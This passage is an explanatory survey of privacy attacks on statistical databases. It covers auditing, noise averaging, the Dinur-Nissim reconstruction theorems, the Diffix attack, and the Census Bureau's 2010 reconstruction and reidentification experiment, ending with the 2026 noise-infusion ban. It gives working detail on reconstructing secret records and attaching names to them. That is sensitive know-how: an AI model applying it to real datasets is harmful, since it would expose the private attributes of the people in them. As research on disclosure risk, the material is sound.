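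For sums, they also wanted to prevent users from narrowing down a value too far, as in the sales example, so they required that the answers not greatly change the probability that a person's value lies in any given small interval. If there was a 2 percent chance that someone earned between $50,000 and $51,000, the chance should still be close to 2 percent after all the answers. To decide on a new query, the auditor generates random datasets that fit the history and refuses if answering would cause a breach in too many of them. Because it decides without looking at the real data, its refusals reveal nothing more about them. But it has to assume in advance how the values are distributed, and a user who knows more than this assumption allows may learn more than the guarantee permits.

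*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) deals with the leaks differently. Its auditor works out everything that each refusal reveals and uses this, along with the answers, to judge later queries. In the test-score example, it would record that the first two scores are near one end of the scale and would identify the answer 50 as dangerous.

A gateway that withholds some of a poser's problems can leak information in the same way if the solver notices that one is missing and can guess why. To prevent this, the gateway would have to decide based on what the solver has already seen, without looking at the private details of the new problem.

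### How often auditors refuse, and what they miss

An auditor is of little use if it refuses most questions. In *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) found that an auditor of a large database needs to refuse few sum queries. The size of the matrix makes this plausible, because an auditor for a database of a million people can answer up to 999,999 independent sums before it must refuse every new one. Nabar and colleagues also developed efficient auditors for users who ask for both maximums and minimums.

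Small databases run out of new answers much sooner, and large ones can too if users ask about small, overlapping groups. Once Audit Expert has used up its *n* − 1 rows, it can provide only totals that the user could already calculate.

An auditor that rarely refuses queries can still reveal a lot to someone with outside knowledge. Audit Expert classifies the $35,000 total for Adams and Baker as safe, but each of them can subtract his own salary and learn the other's. The operators can add a user's prior knowledge to the matrix only if they know what it is. Adam and Wortmann rate the method's robustness as very low because it releases statistics on groups of only a few people. In its favour, they note that an attacker has to know exactly which people each query covers to solve the equations, and that few users know this in most practical applications.

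If each user has a separate log, users can also pool their answers, as they can under overlap control. Operators could keep a single log for everyone, but then all users would have to share the same *n* − 1 totals, and anyone could block a colleague's question by asking a related one first. In 1989, Adam and Wortmann thought it infeasible to account for collusion among several users. They judged auditing impractical except on a dedicated, centralised system with few users and one confidential attribute, but thought it too early to rule the method out completely.

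## Reconstructing secrets from noisy answers

Operators who do not want to refuse a query can give a slightly wrong answer instead. In the college example, two totals revealed Dodd's $15,000 salary. If the database had changed each total by up to $5,000, subtracting one from the other would have shown only that her salary was between $5,000 and $25,000. But an attacker who collects enough noisy answers can often remove the noise, or recover the secrets in spite of it.

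### Averaging away the noise

Denning proposed computing every statistic from a random sample of the matching records. The database keeps each record with probability *p* and drops the others. For a group of *s* people, the typical relative error in a frequency is

√((1 − *p*)/(*ps*)),

which is 10 percent for a group of 100 with *p* = 0.5. A tracker subtracts large numbers to find a small one, so these errors swamp the result. When Denning tried trackers on simulated databases with *p* = 0.9375, the estimates of one person's value were off by 442 to 589 percent on average.

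A simpler control adds a random number to each true answer. If these numbers average zero and the database draws a new one each time, a user can remove most of the error by repeating the query and averaging the answers. If one answer has a typical error of σ, the average of *m* answers has a typical error of σ/√*m*. For a count with a typical error of about 10 people, averaging 400 answers reduces the error to about half a person.

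The database can prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same query. Denning's system did so by choosing the sample according to the wording of the condition. But a user can describe one group in many ways. Men aged 50 or over are also the people who are neither female nor under 50, and adding "or pregnant men" to the condition changes its wording without adding anybody. Denning calculated that pinning down a frequency to within one person, with 95 percent confidence, takes about

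15*s*(1 − *p*)/*p*

versions of the query. With *p* = 0.5, that is over 450 versions for a group of 30 and over 1,500 for a group of 100. Few people would type that many by hand, but Denning accepted that a computer might generate them.

A stricter rule ties the noise to the people in the group, so that every description of the group gets the same answer. A user can get around this by splitting the group in different ways. The number of women is the sum of those who are pregnant and those who are not, and also the sum of those under 20 and those aged 20 or over. Each split uses different groups, so it gives a new estimate of the same total. The algorithm behind an Australian census tool follows the stricter rule, and *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) defeats it by averaging over different queries with the same true answer.

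Averaging works only when the errors are largely independent and centred on zero. Operators could choose errors that do not cancel out, so these attacks do not settle whether better-designed noise would be safe.

### Dinur and Nissim's model

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim asked how large the errors have to be if the operators may choose them in any way they like. Their database holds *n* people with one secret bit each. The bit *d*ᵢ might be 1 if person *i* has a certain disease and 0 if not. A query names a group *S*, and its true answer is the number of 1s in the group:

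*a*(*S*) = the sum of *d*ᵢ over everyone in *S*.

The database replies with a number *r*(*S*) that is within *E* of the true answer. In *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, Dwork and Yekhanin give the example of a true count of 1910 that comes back as 1914 or 1907.

Real databases do not let users list people by number. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* that an attacker can instead select the groups to query by setting conditions on facts already known about everyone, such as age, postcode and job.

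Dinur and Nissim count privacy as broken if an attacker can reconstruct the database's secret bits with a share of errors that shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. Later researchers call such a database **blatantly non-private**. Dwork, Smith and colleagues use a simpler threshold in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, where the attacker must get at least nine tenths of the bits right. Few people would argue that a database this leaky protects privacy, so the definition is useful even if people disagree about what privacy is.

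### The exhaustive attack

The attacker asks about every possible group, which takes 2ⁿ queries, then searches all lists of *n* bits for one that fits every reply. A list *c* fits if, for every group *S*, the number of 1s that *c* assigns to *S* is within *E* of *r*(*S*). At least one list fits, because the true one does.

Other lists may fit too, but Dinur and Nissim proved that each of them differs from the truth in at most 4*E* places:

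1. Let *A* be the people whose true bit is 1 but whose bit in *c* is 0. The true count for *A* is |*A*|, the number of people in it, while the count according to *c* is 0.
2. The attacker asked about every group, including *A*. The reply *r*(*A*) is within *E* of |*A*|, because the database is never off by more than *E*. It is also within *E* of 0, because *c* fits every reply.
3. Two numbers that are both within *E* of *r*(*A*) are at most 2*E* apart, so |*A*| ≤ 2*E*.
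4. Let *B* be the people whose true bit is 0 but whose bit in *c* is 1. The true count for *B* is 0 and the count according to *c* is |*B*|, so the same reasoning gives |*B*| ≤ 2*E*.
5. The list *c* is wrong only about the people in *A* and *B*, and there are at most 4*E* of them.

With *n* = 1,000 and *E* = 10, the attacker gets at most 40 people wrong and recovers at least 96 percent of the bits. The attacker never learns who is in *A* or *B*, but does not need to, because the queries covered every group. The proof makes no assumption about how the operators picked the errors, so the limit of 4*E* holds even if they studied the data and chose each error to be as misleading as possible.

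Nobody could carry out this attack on 1,000 people, because it would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ queries, a number with 302 digits. But the proof rules out something many statisticians wanted, a "noisy table" that operators publish once and researchers can then use to answer any question accurately. Such a table would in effect answer all 2ⁿ queries, so anyone with enough computing power could reconstruct the secret bits from it.

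With errors as large as 5 percent of *n*, the attacker needs an enormous number of queries. Suppose the operators delete a random half of the records and answer every query by doubling the count from the remaining half. The errors across *m* queries are then at most about √(*n* log *m*), so the operators can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with *n* and stay within 5 percent. If the bits are random, no attacker can expect to get more than about 75 percent of them right, because guessing recovers only about half of the deleted bits.

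### A faster attack with random groups

Dinur and Nissim's other attack is fast enough to run on a computer, but it needs more accurate answers.

The attacker chooses each group at random, tossing a coin for each person to decide whether to include them. For *n* people, the original version uses about *n* log² *n* groups, or roughly 100,000 for 1,000 people, ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms. Later analyses reduced this to a constant multiple of *n*.

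The attacker then looks for values that fit all the replies. Searching for a list of 0s and 1s can take far too long, for much the same reason that auditing yes-or-no data does. So the attacker lets each person's value be any number from 0 to 1, uses linear programming to find a solution efficiently, and rounds each value to the nearer of 0 and 1.

To see why this works, suppose the rounded list is wrong about *D* people. Before rounding, the value for each of them was at least ½ away from the truth. For a random group, the gap between the true count and the count according to these values is then a random sum with a standard deviation of at least

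½ √(*D* × ¼) = √*D*/4.

But both counts must be within *E* of the reply, so the gap cannot exceed 2*E*. If √*D*/4 is much larger than 2*E*, a single random group has a good chance of exposing the mistake, and the false values are very unlikely to fit the replies to all the queries. Any values that do fit must have *D* no larger than a constant times *E*², which is a small fraction of *n* when *E* is well below √*n*.

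A full proof has to rule out infinitely many bad solutions at once, but it only needs to check a fine grid of them, because nearby solutions give similar counts. The size of the grid grows exponentially with *n*, while the chance that any one bad solution survives shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. A large enough multiple of *n* queries is therefore very likely to eliminate them all.

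The square root of *n* appears because it is roughly the amount by which the number of ill people varies between random groups. Suppose 500,000 of a million people are ill. A random group that includes each person with probability ½ will contain about 250,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 354. If the operators may be off by 1,000, which is √*n*, they can reply "250,000" to every random query and stay within their limit more than 99 percent of the time. These replies reveal the total number of cases but nothing about who is ill. If the errors must be well below 354, the replies have to vary with the group, and that variation reveals who is ill.

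### Wildly wrong answers

Dinur and Nissim assumed that no answer is off by more than *E*. Operators might hope to get around their result by answering most queries accurately and the rest with nonsense.

Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, showed that this fails if fewer than about 23.9 percent of the answers are nonsense. Their attack borrows from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message after interference has corrupted part of it. Here the database is the message, the true answers are its encoded version, and the operators' errors are the interference. In each query, the attacker gives every person a random weight drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and asks for the weighted sum of the bits. The attacker then finds the bit values whose weighted sums are closest to the replies, measured by adding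 up the sizes of the differences across all queries.

A false list can beat the true one only if it gains enough on the nonsense answers to make up for fitting the honest ones badly. Suppose for simplicity that the honest answers are exact. Then the false list can win only if the absolute differences between its weighted sums and the true list's add up to at least as much on the nonsense answers as on all the others. The differences follow a bell curve, so the largest 23.9 percent of them make up half of their total size. The true list therefore wins if the share of nonsense answers is below 23.9 percent, but above it, operators who know the queries can make the method return any database they like.

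A slower attack, which tries every possible list, works as long as slightly more than half the answers are accurate. Exactly half is not enough, because an operator could answer half the queries from the real database and half from a copy with every bit flipped, an example Dwork and Yekhanin describe, and a user could not tell which database was real. Even then, the attacker can narrow the possibilities to two lists, one of which is almost entirely correct.

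Adding large random noise to most of the answers does not prevent reconstruction either, if the operators draw the noise independently and it is about as likely to be positive as negative. Dwork and colleagues showed that almost every answer then needs noise of at least order √*n*. Researchers still use these results to prove limits on private algorithms. *Subgraph Counting with Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) relies on a version in which an attacker recovers 99 percent of random bits when four fifths of the answers to random queries are accurate to within a small multiple of √*n*.

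### Fixed questions and a short calculation

Dwork and Yekhanin found an attack that needs no random queries and hardly any computation. Each query after the first adds the bits of half the people and subtracts those of the other half, in a pattern called a Hadamard matrix. For four people whose secret bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the queries are:

| Query | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | True answer | Noisy reply |
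|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | + | − | + | − | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | + | + | − | − | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | 1 | 2 |

To estimate a person's bit, the attacker adds or subtracts the replies according to the signs in that person's column, divides by 4, and rounds to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. For person 2, this gives (4 − 0 − 1 − 2)/4 = 0.25, which rounds to 0. The other three estimates are 1.25, 0.75 and 1.75, which all round to 1. The attacker has recovered all four bits, although three of the four replies were wrong.

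Because of how the pattern is built, the sum of the squared errors in the estimates is exactly 1/*n* of the sum in the replies. If each of the *n* replies is off by at most *E*, the sum for the replies is at most *nE*², so the sum for the estimates is at most *E*². An estimate rounds the wrong way only if it is off by at least ½, which adds at least ¼ to that sum. The attacker therefore gets at most 4*E*² bits wrong.

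If the database gives only plain counts, the attacker can get each mixed answer by subtracting one count from another. This can double the error, and it raises the limit on wrong bits to 16*E*². In a database of a million people where every count is off by at most 50, the attacker would get at most 40,000 bits wrong, or 4 percent. But for 1,000 people and an error of 10, the limit is 1,600, which guarantees nothing because there are only 1,000 bits. The exhaustive attack would get at most 40 wrong there, but it needs an impossible number of queries.

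| Attack | Queries | Errors it can tolerate | Worst-case computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2ⁿ | A small fixed fraction of *n* | Exponential in *n* |
| Linear programming (Dinur and Nissim) | About *n* log² *n* | Well below √*n* on every answer | About *n*⁵ log⁴ *n* |
| Error correction (Dwork and colleagues) | A multiple of *n* | Well below √*n* on at least 76.1 percent of answers, any size on the rest | About *n*⁵ |
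| Hadamard pattern (Dwork and Yekhanin) | *n* | Well below √*n* on every answer | About *n* log *n* |

All these methods need about *n* queries before they reveal anything, and then they reveal almost everything. Dwork and Yekhanin also devised an attack on one chosen person that needs the same number of queries whatever the size of the database. It works even if almost half the answers are nonsense, but the user must be able to give some people much more weight than others, and the errors in the good answers must be smaller than the largest weight. Dwork and Yekhanin call this the weakest aspect of the result.

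In all of these attacks, the attacker can choose the questions before seeing any answers, and random questions often work. An observer who doesn't choose the questions, such as a solver working on problems that others pose, could therefore do the same calculation after receiving enough answers about suitably varied groups. If a gateway slightly blurred each problem but many problems depended on the same private facts, the blurring might not protect those facts for long.

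### The fundamental law and what lies behind it

In their textbook on differential privacy, Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth call the general lesson the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* states it as "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

The theorems are narrower than this. They apply to counts and other weighted sums, and "overly accurate" has no fixed meaning in them, because the noise required depends on the number of questions. In their survey, Dwork and colleagues state the trade for *m* random queries, where *m* can be anything from 1.1*n* to 2ⁿ. An attacker can recover at least nine tenths of the bits if every error is below

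*c* √(*n* log(*m*/*n*)),

where *c* is a constant. When *m* is a small multiple of *n*, this is about √*n*. When *m* is close to 2ⁿ, the logarithm is close to *n* and the limit becomes a fixed fraction of *n*, as in the exhaustive attack.

The kind of question also matters. Suppose the database lists people in order of age, and users may ask only how many people below a given age have the disease. In one possible database the bits run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and in another they run 0, 1, 0, 1. The two databases differ on every person, but their counts below any given age differ by at most one. If the answers can be off by one, users cannot tell the two databases apart, however many such questions they ask.

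The survey turns this into a general test called **partial discrepancy**. For any two databases that differ on at least a certain share of people, some query makes their answers differ most. The partial discrepancy is the smallest such maximum difference across all these pairs. If it is greater than 2*E*, no badly wrong list can fit all the replies, so an attacker with enough computing power will succeed. If it is smaller, two very different databases could both have produced the same replies, and no attacker can reliably tell which is real.

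Random groups pass this test easily, and so do many ordinary statistics. Tables that count people with a combination of traits, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, can allow reconstruction if the number of published figures is a large enough multiple of *n*. Even the coefficients of a regression that predicts the secret bit from public data can serve as equations for the attacker.

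*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) objects that Dinur and Nissim assume strictly bounded noise, and that many different databases may fit the same published statistics. The work on nonsense answers and random noise largely answers the first objection. The second is correct when the statistics are few or have the wrong form, as the age example shows. But when the statistics cover enough varied groups accurately enough, all the databases that fit them are nearly the same, so it hardly matters which one the attacker picks.

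Operators can also avoid Dinur and Nissim's negative result by answering far fewer queries than there are people in the database. Dwork and Nissim note in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that such a limit becomes realistic as databases grow. A database of a million records might still be useful to researchers if limited to several thousand queries, and the noise needed to protect those answers can be much smaller than √*n*.

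Limits on the attacker also help, to a point. Errors of less than 25,000 will not protect the bits of a million people from an attacker who can ask all 2ⁿ questions. If the attacker has only a realistic amount of time, errors of around 1,000 can defeat the fast attacks. Assuming the attacker has a slower computer helps little, because the Hadamard calculation is so quick.

None of these escapes guarantees privacy. Deleting half the records prevents reconstruction of the whole database, but if the operators publish the remaining half, everyone in it loses all privacy. The survey also describes tracing attacks, which determine whether a particular person is in the database and can succeed with more noise than reconstruction can tolerate. As Ullman (2017) points out in *Reconstruction Attacks*, the theorems thus show how much noise is too little for any private method. Showing that some amount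 is enough requires a definition of what the noise should achieve.

### What counts as reconstruction

A high score does not always prove that an attack has worked. If 4 percent of people have a disease, guessing that nobody has it is correct for 96 percent of them. The theorems avoid this problem because the attack has to succeed whatever the secret bits are. The problem returns when the secrets are photographs or texts, some of which are easy to guess.

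*Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) begins with a rule *R* for deciding whether a guess matches a dataset. For records made of bits, the rule might require the guess to differ from some record in at most a small fraction of its bits, as in one definition from *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025). Earlier definitions compared the attacker's success with that of the best fixed guess, made without seeing anything. This comparison is sensible if every large collection of images includes the *Mona Lisa*, because an attacker who "recovers" the painting has done no better than someone who guessed it blindly.

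The comparison fails when the collection also includes photographs of private citizens. Blindly guessing the *Mona Lisa* succeeds almost every time, so no attacker can have a noticeably higher success rate, even one who recovers a citizen's photograph. Setting a threshold above which a guess is too easy to count as a success does not solve this in general, because a threshold that suits photographs would make no sense for random bits, where every guess about a single bit is right half the time.

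Cohen and colleagues therefore compare attackers with themselves. Draw two datasets, *S* and *T*, independently from the same source, and let the attacker see only the output computed from *S*. The attacker then makes a guess *z*. The system has **Narcissus resiliency** if, for every attacker,

Pr[*z* matches *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*z* matches *T*] + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers chosen in advance. The *Mona Lisa* matches *S* and *T* equally often, so guessing it does not count as an attack. A citizen's photograph that matches *S* will almost never match *T*, so recovering it does. If the task is to name *k* random bits correctly, an attacker has to succeed noticeably more often than 2⁻ᵏ, the rate for pure guessing. With suitable choices of *R*, the definition includes differential privacy and the security of encryption as special cases.

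This definition is of little use to someone who has only a finished AI model and wants to show that it contains a particular text, because nobody is drawing new datasets and the outsider may not know how the developers trained the model. Calling a text extractable whenever some program produces it from the model is too broad, since the program could ignore the model and print the text. Requiring the program to be shorter than the text does not always fix this, because a very short program can print "34" a thousand times without the model.

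Cohen and colleagues instead compare the length of the attack program, *L*, with the text's **Kolmogorov complexity**, *K*, which is the length of the shortest program that could produce a matching text without the model. They score the extraction as 1 − *L*/*K*. If a 200-character program gets a passage out of a model, and the shortest program that could print it without the model is 10,000 characters long, the score is 0.98, and almost all of the information must have come from the model.

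Cohen and colleagues do not claim that their definition covers every case, and they doubt that any single definition could. Their measure of extraction also depends on *K*, which no general method can calculate. Someone checking a claimed extraction can try many compression programs to see whether any makes the text nearly as short as the attack program, but they may all miss a pattern in the text.

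## Reconstruction attacks on real systems

For 15 years, companies that sold privacy software could dismiss Dinur and Nissim's theorem as pure theory. The law gave them some grounds, since the European Union's data protection regulation considers only the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, therefore tried a reconstruction attack on a commercial product. They knew of no earlier successful attempt.

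### The attack on Diffix

The attack targeted Diffix, a program from the company Aircloak that sits between an analyst and a sensitive database. Analysts could ask for as many counts as they liked, and Diffix added a little noise to each answer, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The noise depended on the wording of the query and the records it covered, so analysts couldn't average it out by repeating a query. Each extra condition in a query added another layer of noise with a standard deviation of 1. Diffix also withheld very small counts and banned OR and many mathematical operations, partly to stop users from averaging over different wordings of the same question.

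From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks on Diffix. It let researchers query five datasets through the system and gave them complete copies of the data to use as background knowledge.

The attack needs counts for many random groups. Describing a random group usually takes many conditions, and each one makes the answer noisier, so the noise rule seemed to prevent the attack. Cohen and Nissim avoided the extra noise by using a single condition based on arithmetic on the clients' ID numbers. Each query multiplied the ID number by a prime, raised the result to a power, and included the client if a chosen digit was divisible by 2 (or, in other queries, by 5). With the prime 2, the power 0.7 and the first decimal digit, client 2501 gives 388.51 and client 2502 gives 388.62, so a query that requires an even digit includes the second client but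 not the first. Groups selected this way were random enough for the attack. Combining 25 primes, 5 digit positions, 14 powers and 2 divisors produced 3,500 queries.

The database listed 827 real loans from a Czech bank, each with a status from A to D. Cohen and Nissim tried to find which loans had status C, starting with the 73 clients numbered between 2000 and 3000. Diffix's answers had noise with a standard deviation of 4. They fed these answers into the linear program from Dwork, McSherry and Talwar's work on wildly wrong answers, which classified all 73 correctly. They repeated the attack on three other ranges, with 110, 130 and 142 clients, again without error.

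The attack could have used fewer queries. In simulations with 100 clients and the same amount of noise, 1,150 queries were enough for an average accuracy of 95 percent, and 2,050 were enough for 99 percent. More noise would have reduced accuracy only gradually. With 2,550 queries, the average accuracy did not fall below 95 percent until the standard deviation of the noise reached 7. A laptop solved each linear program in less than four seconds.

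One weakness of the attack was that Cohen and Nissim had to know the ID numbers in advance. In another simulation, they used the same method to find which of 100 possible numbers belonged to real clients. It found 11 of the 12 that did, with no false positives.

Aircloak confirmed that the attack had achieved the best possible score under the contest's rules. The company later reported that only two teams had succeeded and that it had fixed both problems, though Cohen and Nissim had not examined the fixes. *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a later version of the software, includes a variant of the attack that selects people by fragments of a text column. This variant requires a column of largely random strings, such as machine-generated identifiers, and an attacker who already knows all of them. Few attackers have that knowledge, so the redesign makes the attack much harder but does not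 rule it out.

Diffix adjusted the noise to the complexity of each query but did not limit the number of queries. It had the same flaw as the size limits that trackers defeat, because it handled each query separately.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

Cohen and Nissim could choose their own questions. Someone who attacks a census has to work with whatever tables the government has published.

After the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people. Many of these statistics describe a single census block, which may have only one resident. To protect people, the Bureau swapped some households' records between locations before calculating the totals it published. It considered the individual records too sensitive to release, even after swapping. Researchers could get only a 10 percent sample, in which the smallest areas identified had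 at least 100,000 people.

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested whether the published totals revealed those records anyway. The team, whose members worked for the Bureau or its contractors, released its first results in 2019 and later refined them. It used 34 of the published tables, which count people by sex, age, race and ethnicity (here, whether someone is Hispanic). Most of the tables cover blocks, and the rest give more precise ages for tracts, which are larger areas made up of blocks. For populated areas, the tables contain about 5 billion independent statistics.

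The simplest case is a block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows that the block has a single resident, who is white. Another shows a white man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. Combining the three tables gives his full record, which no single table contains.

For larger blocks, the team treated each published count as an equation, much as an auditor does. They used integer-programming software, which finds whole-number solutions to large sets of equations, to search for a set of records for each block and tract that reproduced all the published counts. The Bureau had added no noise to the totals, so the equations held exactly for the swapped file.

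One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The table of sex by age shows one man aged 67 to 69, and the same table for white residents also shows one, so he must be white. Further deductions of this kind leave only one possible set of 16 records.

The team also calculated how much two solutions for the same block could differ. It sorted ages into the 38 groups that the block tables allow, which are single years up to 21 and mostly five-year ranges after that. Only one solution exists for 70 percent of populated blocks, which are home to 97 million people. Across the country, at most 20.1 percent of the records in any solution can differ from those in the swapped file. Anyone can calculate these limits from public data, so an attacker can tell which blocks have only one solution.

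Abowd and colleagues then compared their reconstruction with people's confidential census responses:

- 46.6 percent of the records matched on block, sex, race, ethnicity and exact age.
- 91.9 percent matched when age only had to be in the right group.

The gap exists because block tables give adults' ages mostly as ranges. Tract tables narrow down the exact ages but often leave several possibilities. Swapping accounts for some of the other mismatches, since even the Bureau's swapped file matched only 96.4 percent of the responses by age group.

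### Putting names to the records

A reconstructed record has no name. To attach one, an attacker needs a list of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The attacker looks for a reconstructed record with the same block, sex and age as someone on the list, and assumes that person has the race and ethnicity given in the record.

Abowd and colleagues tried this with two lists. The first combined commercial databases the Bureau bought between 2009 and 2011. The second used details from the census responses, to represent an attacker with excellent information.

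| | Commercial list | Accurate list |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 286.7 million | 276.0 million |
| Linked to a reconstructed record | 166.1 million | 267.8 million |
| Race and ethnicity confirmed correct | 68.5 million | 208.5 million |
| Confirmed, as a share of the list | 23.9% | 75.5% |

The commercial list did worse largely because only 37 percent of its entries agreed with a census response on the person, block, sex and age group.

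Earlier worst-case figures put confirmed matches at about 180 million, or 58 percent of the population. The blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021) reports that John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

### How well guessing does

The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper disagreed. They compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group, because the Bureau had not checked how many matches would occur by chance. They ran their own simulation and concluded that chance would produce most of the matches.

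The Bureau team's later figures support them for the population as a whole. Abowd and colleagues compared the reconstruction with two kinds of guess. One gives everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block, and the other picks at random in proportion to each group's share of the block's population. The table shows how often each method was right about the people it linked to a record.

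| | Everyone, commercial list | Everyone, accurate list | People who stand out, commercial list | People who stand out, accurate list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Most common answer in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

With the commercial list, simply guessing the majority race of a person's block was right more often than the reconstruction. The guess works because people tend to live near others of the same race. Francis, one of the designers of Diffix, argues in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) that such guessing is not an attack, because the Bureau intends people to be able to infer a block's majority race.

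Abowd and colleagues accept that principle, and regard an inference as a breach only if it depends on the person's own record. For example, 96.7 percent of the people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified as white in 2020, so anyone can guess that a particular resident is white. That guess isn't a breach, because it would be just as good if she had never filled in her census form.

The last two columns of the table therefore matter more than the first two. They cover the roughly 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differs from the most common one in their block, who are the only person of their sex and age group there, and whose block has only one possible reconstruction. With the accurate list, the attack linked 2.4 million of them to a record and was correct for 2.3 million of those. Guessing from the neighbours nearly always fails for these people, so the attack must be using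 their own census answers.

The critics have shown that the national match rate is poor evidence of a leak, but the Bureau team has shown that a leak exists for a much smaller group. Abowd and colleagues obtained the 95 percent figure by using confidential responses to determine who belonged to that group. An outsider would have to rely on the reconstruction, in which swapping has put some records in the wrong place, and so could not be sure of the same success rate.

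Ruggles also argues that a real investigator would give up after discovering that most of the reconstructed records are wrong. This objection is reasonable if exact ages matter, since fewer than half the records match on exact age. But an investigator who needs only age groups can focus on the blocks with a single solution.

Muralidhar (2022) objects in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each assigning different identities to people. Abowd and colleagues reply that the number of solutions matters less than how much they differ. A block may have many solutions that disagree only about whether a woman is 31 or 33, and all of them would still reveal her race. The Abowd team's calculation answers the objection for the 97 million people in blocks with one solution, but it leaves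 some doubt about race and ethnicity in other blocks.

*Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that produces many reconstructions and ranks each record by how often it appears across them. An attacker can use only the highest-ranked records, so the attack does not depend on a unique solution. The Census Bureau's chief scientist and her predecessor endorsed the paper's conclusions, including the advice to protect statistics with noise.

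*An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) disputes that the ranking puts anyone's privacy at risk. A high rank alone does not prove a breach, since a record may keep appearing only because many people in the area share those traits. As with the Bureau's experiment, the test is whether the method beats a guess made without the person's data.

People also disagree about how much harm this does, since many would not mind a stranger learning their race. Abowd and colleagues say they used race and ethnicity only as an example, and that a similar attack might reveal that a couple is in a same-sex marriage, that a child is adopted or that a household has more people than its lease allows. That seems plausible, because the Bureau also published household tables, but they did not try to reconstruct households.

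### The alternatives the Bureau tested

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with random noise, using a privacy budget to control the amount. Abowd and colleagues tested this method on the 2010 data. The attack's success rate for the people who stand out fell from 95 percent to about 22 percent, about the same as random guessing.

Other methods did worse. Swapping 5 percent of homes left the success rate above 97 percent. Swapping half still left it at 76 to 78 percent and made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 method did. The team also considered withholding risky figures, as the Bureau had done in 1980. Those rules would have removed up to 87.7 percent of the block-level tables that states use to draw voting districts, and the remaining figures would still have had no provable protection against reconstruction.

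### The ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the US government banned the method that had performed best in these tests. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using "noise infusion" in any statistical product. The two agencies should instead make figures less detailed, for instance by rounding them or grouping people into broader categories, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

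The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method. The order does not affect data the Bureau has already published, including the 2020 census. The Bureau calls the policy "a positive shift" and says it responds to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. It plans to release demonstration data in mid-2027, before settling on a method for the 2030 census.

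Publishing less detail can protect people if the Bureau removes enough. But the 2010 block tables already grouped most adults' ages into ranges, and 97 million people still lived in blocks where only one set of records fit the tables. Rounding adds errors, but Dinur and Nissim's results apply to errors of any origin, so lightly rounding a large number of tables would not be safe.

Five research and data organisations similarly expect less privacy, less usable data, or both, according to the PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). Johnson and Bowen note in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau closer to its 1980 standards, which the Bureau's own simulated attacks had shown to be inadequate. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that Bureau leaders said at a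 statistics conference in August that they were not discontinuing any data products. But Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that officials conceded the ban would make some data impossible to publish.

In September 2025, a Florida congressman, two political groups and others sued over the statistical methods used in the 2020 census. According to Democracy Docket's *Florida Census Statistical Method Challenge* (2026), their objections include the errors that the Bureau added to protect confidentiality, and they want to stop it from using the same methods in 2030. They lost before a three-judge federal court on July 7, 2026, and appealed to the Supreme Court.

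The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* asks the Supreme Court to uphold that judgment. It raises the questions of whether the plaintiffs have the right to sue over the Bureau's estimates for people it failed to reach and whether they sued too late. The Court might rule on those questions without mentioning noise. Pedroso (2026) reports in *ICYMI* that voters supported by the National Redistricting Foundation also asked the Court in October to reject the challenge.

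The government has proposed dropping the questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. Nobody could then reconstruct those two answers from the census tables, but the answers to the remaining questions would still need protection.

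## Noise matched to one person's influence

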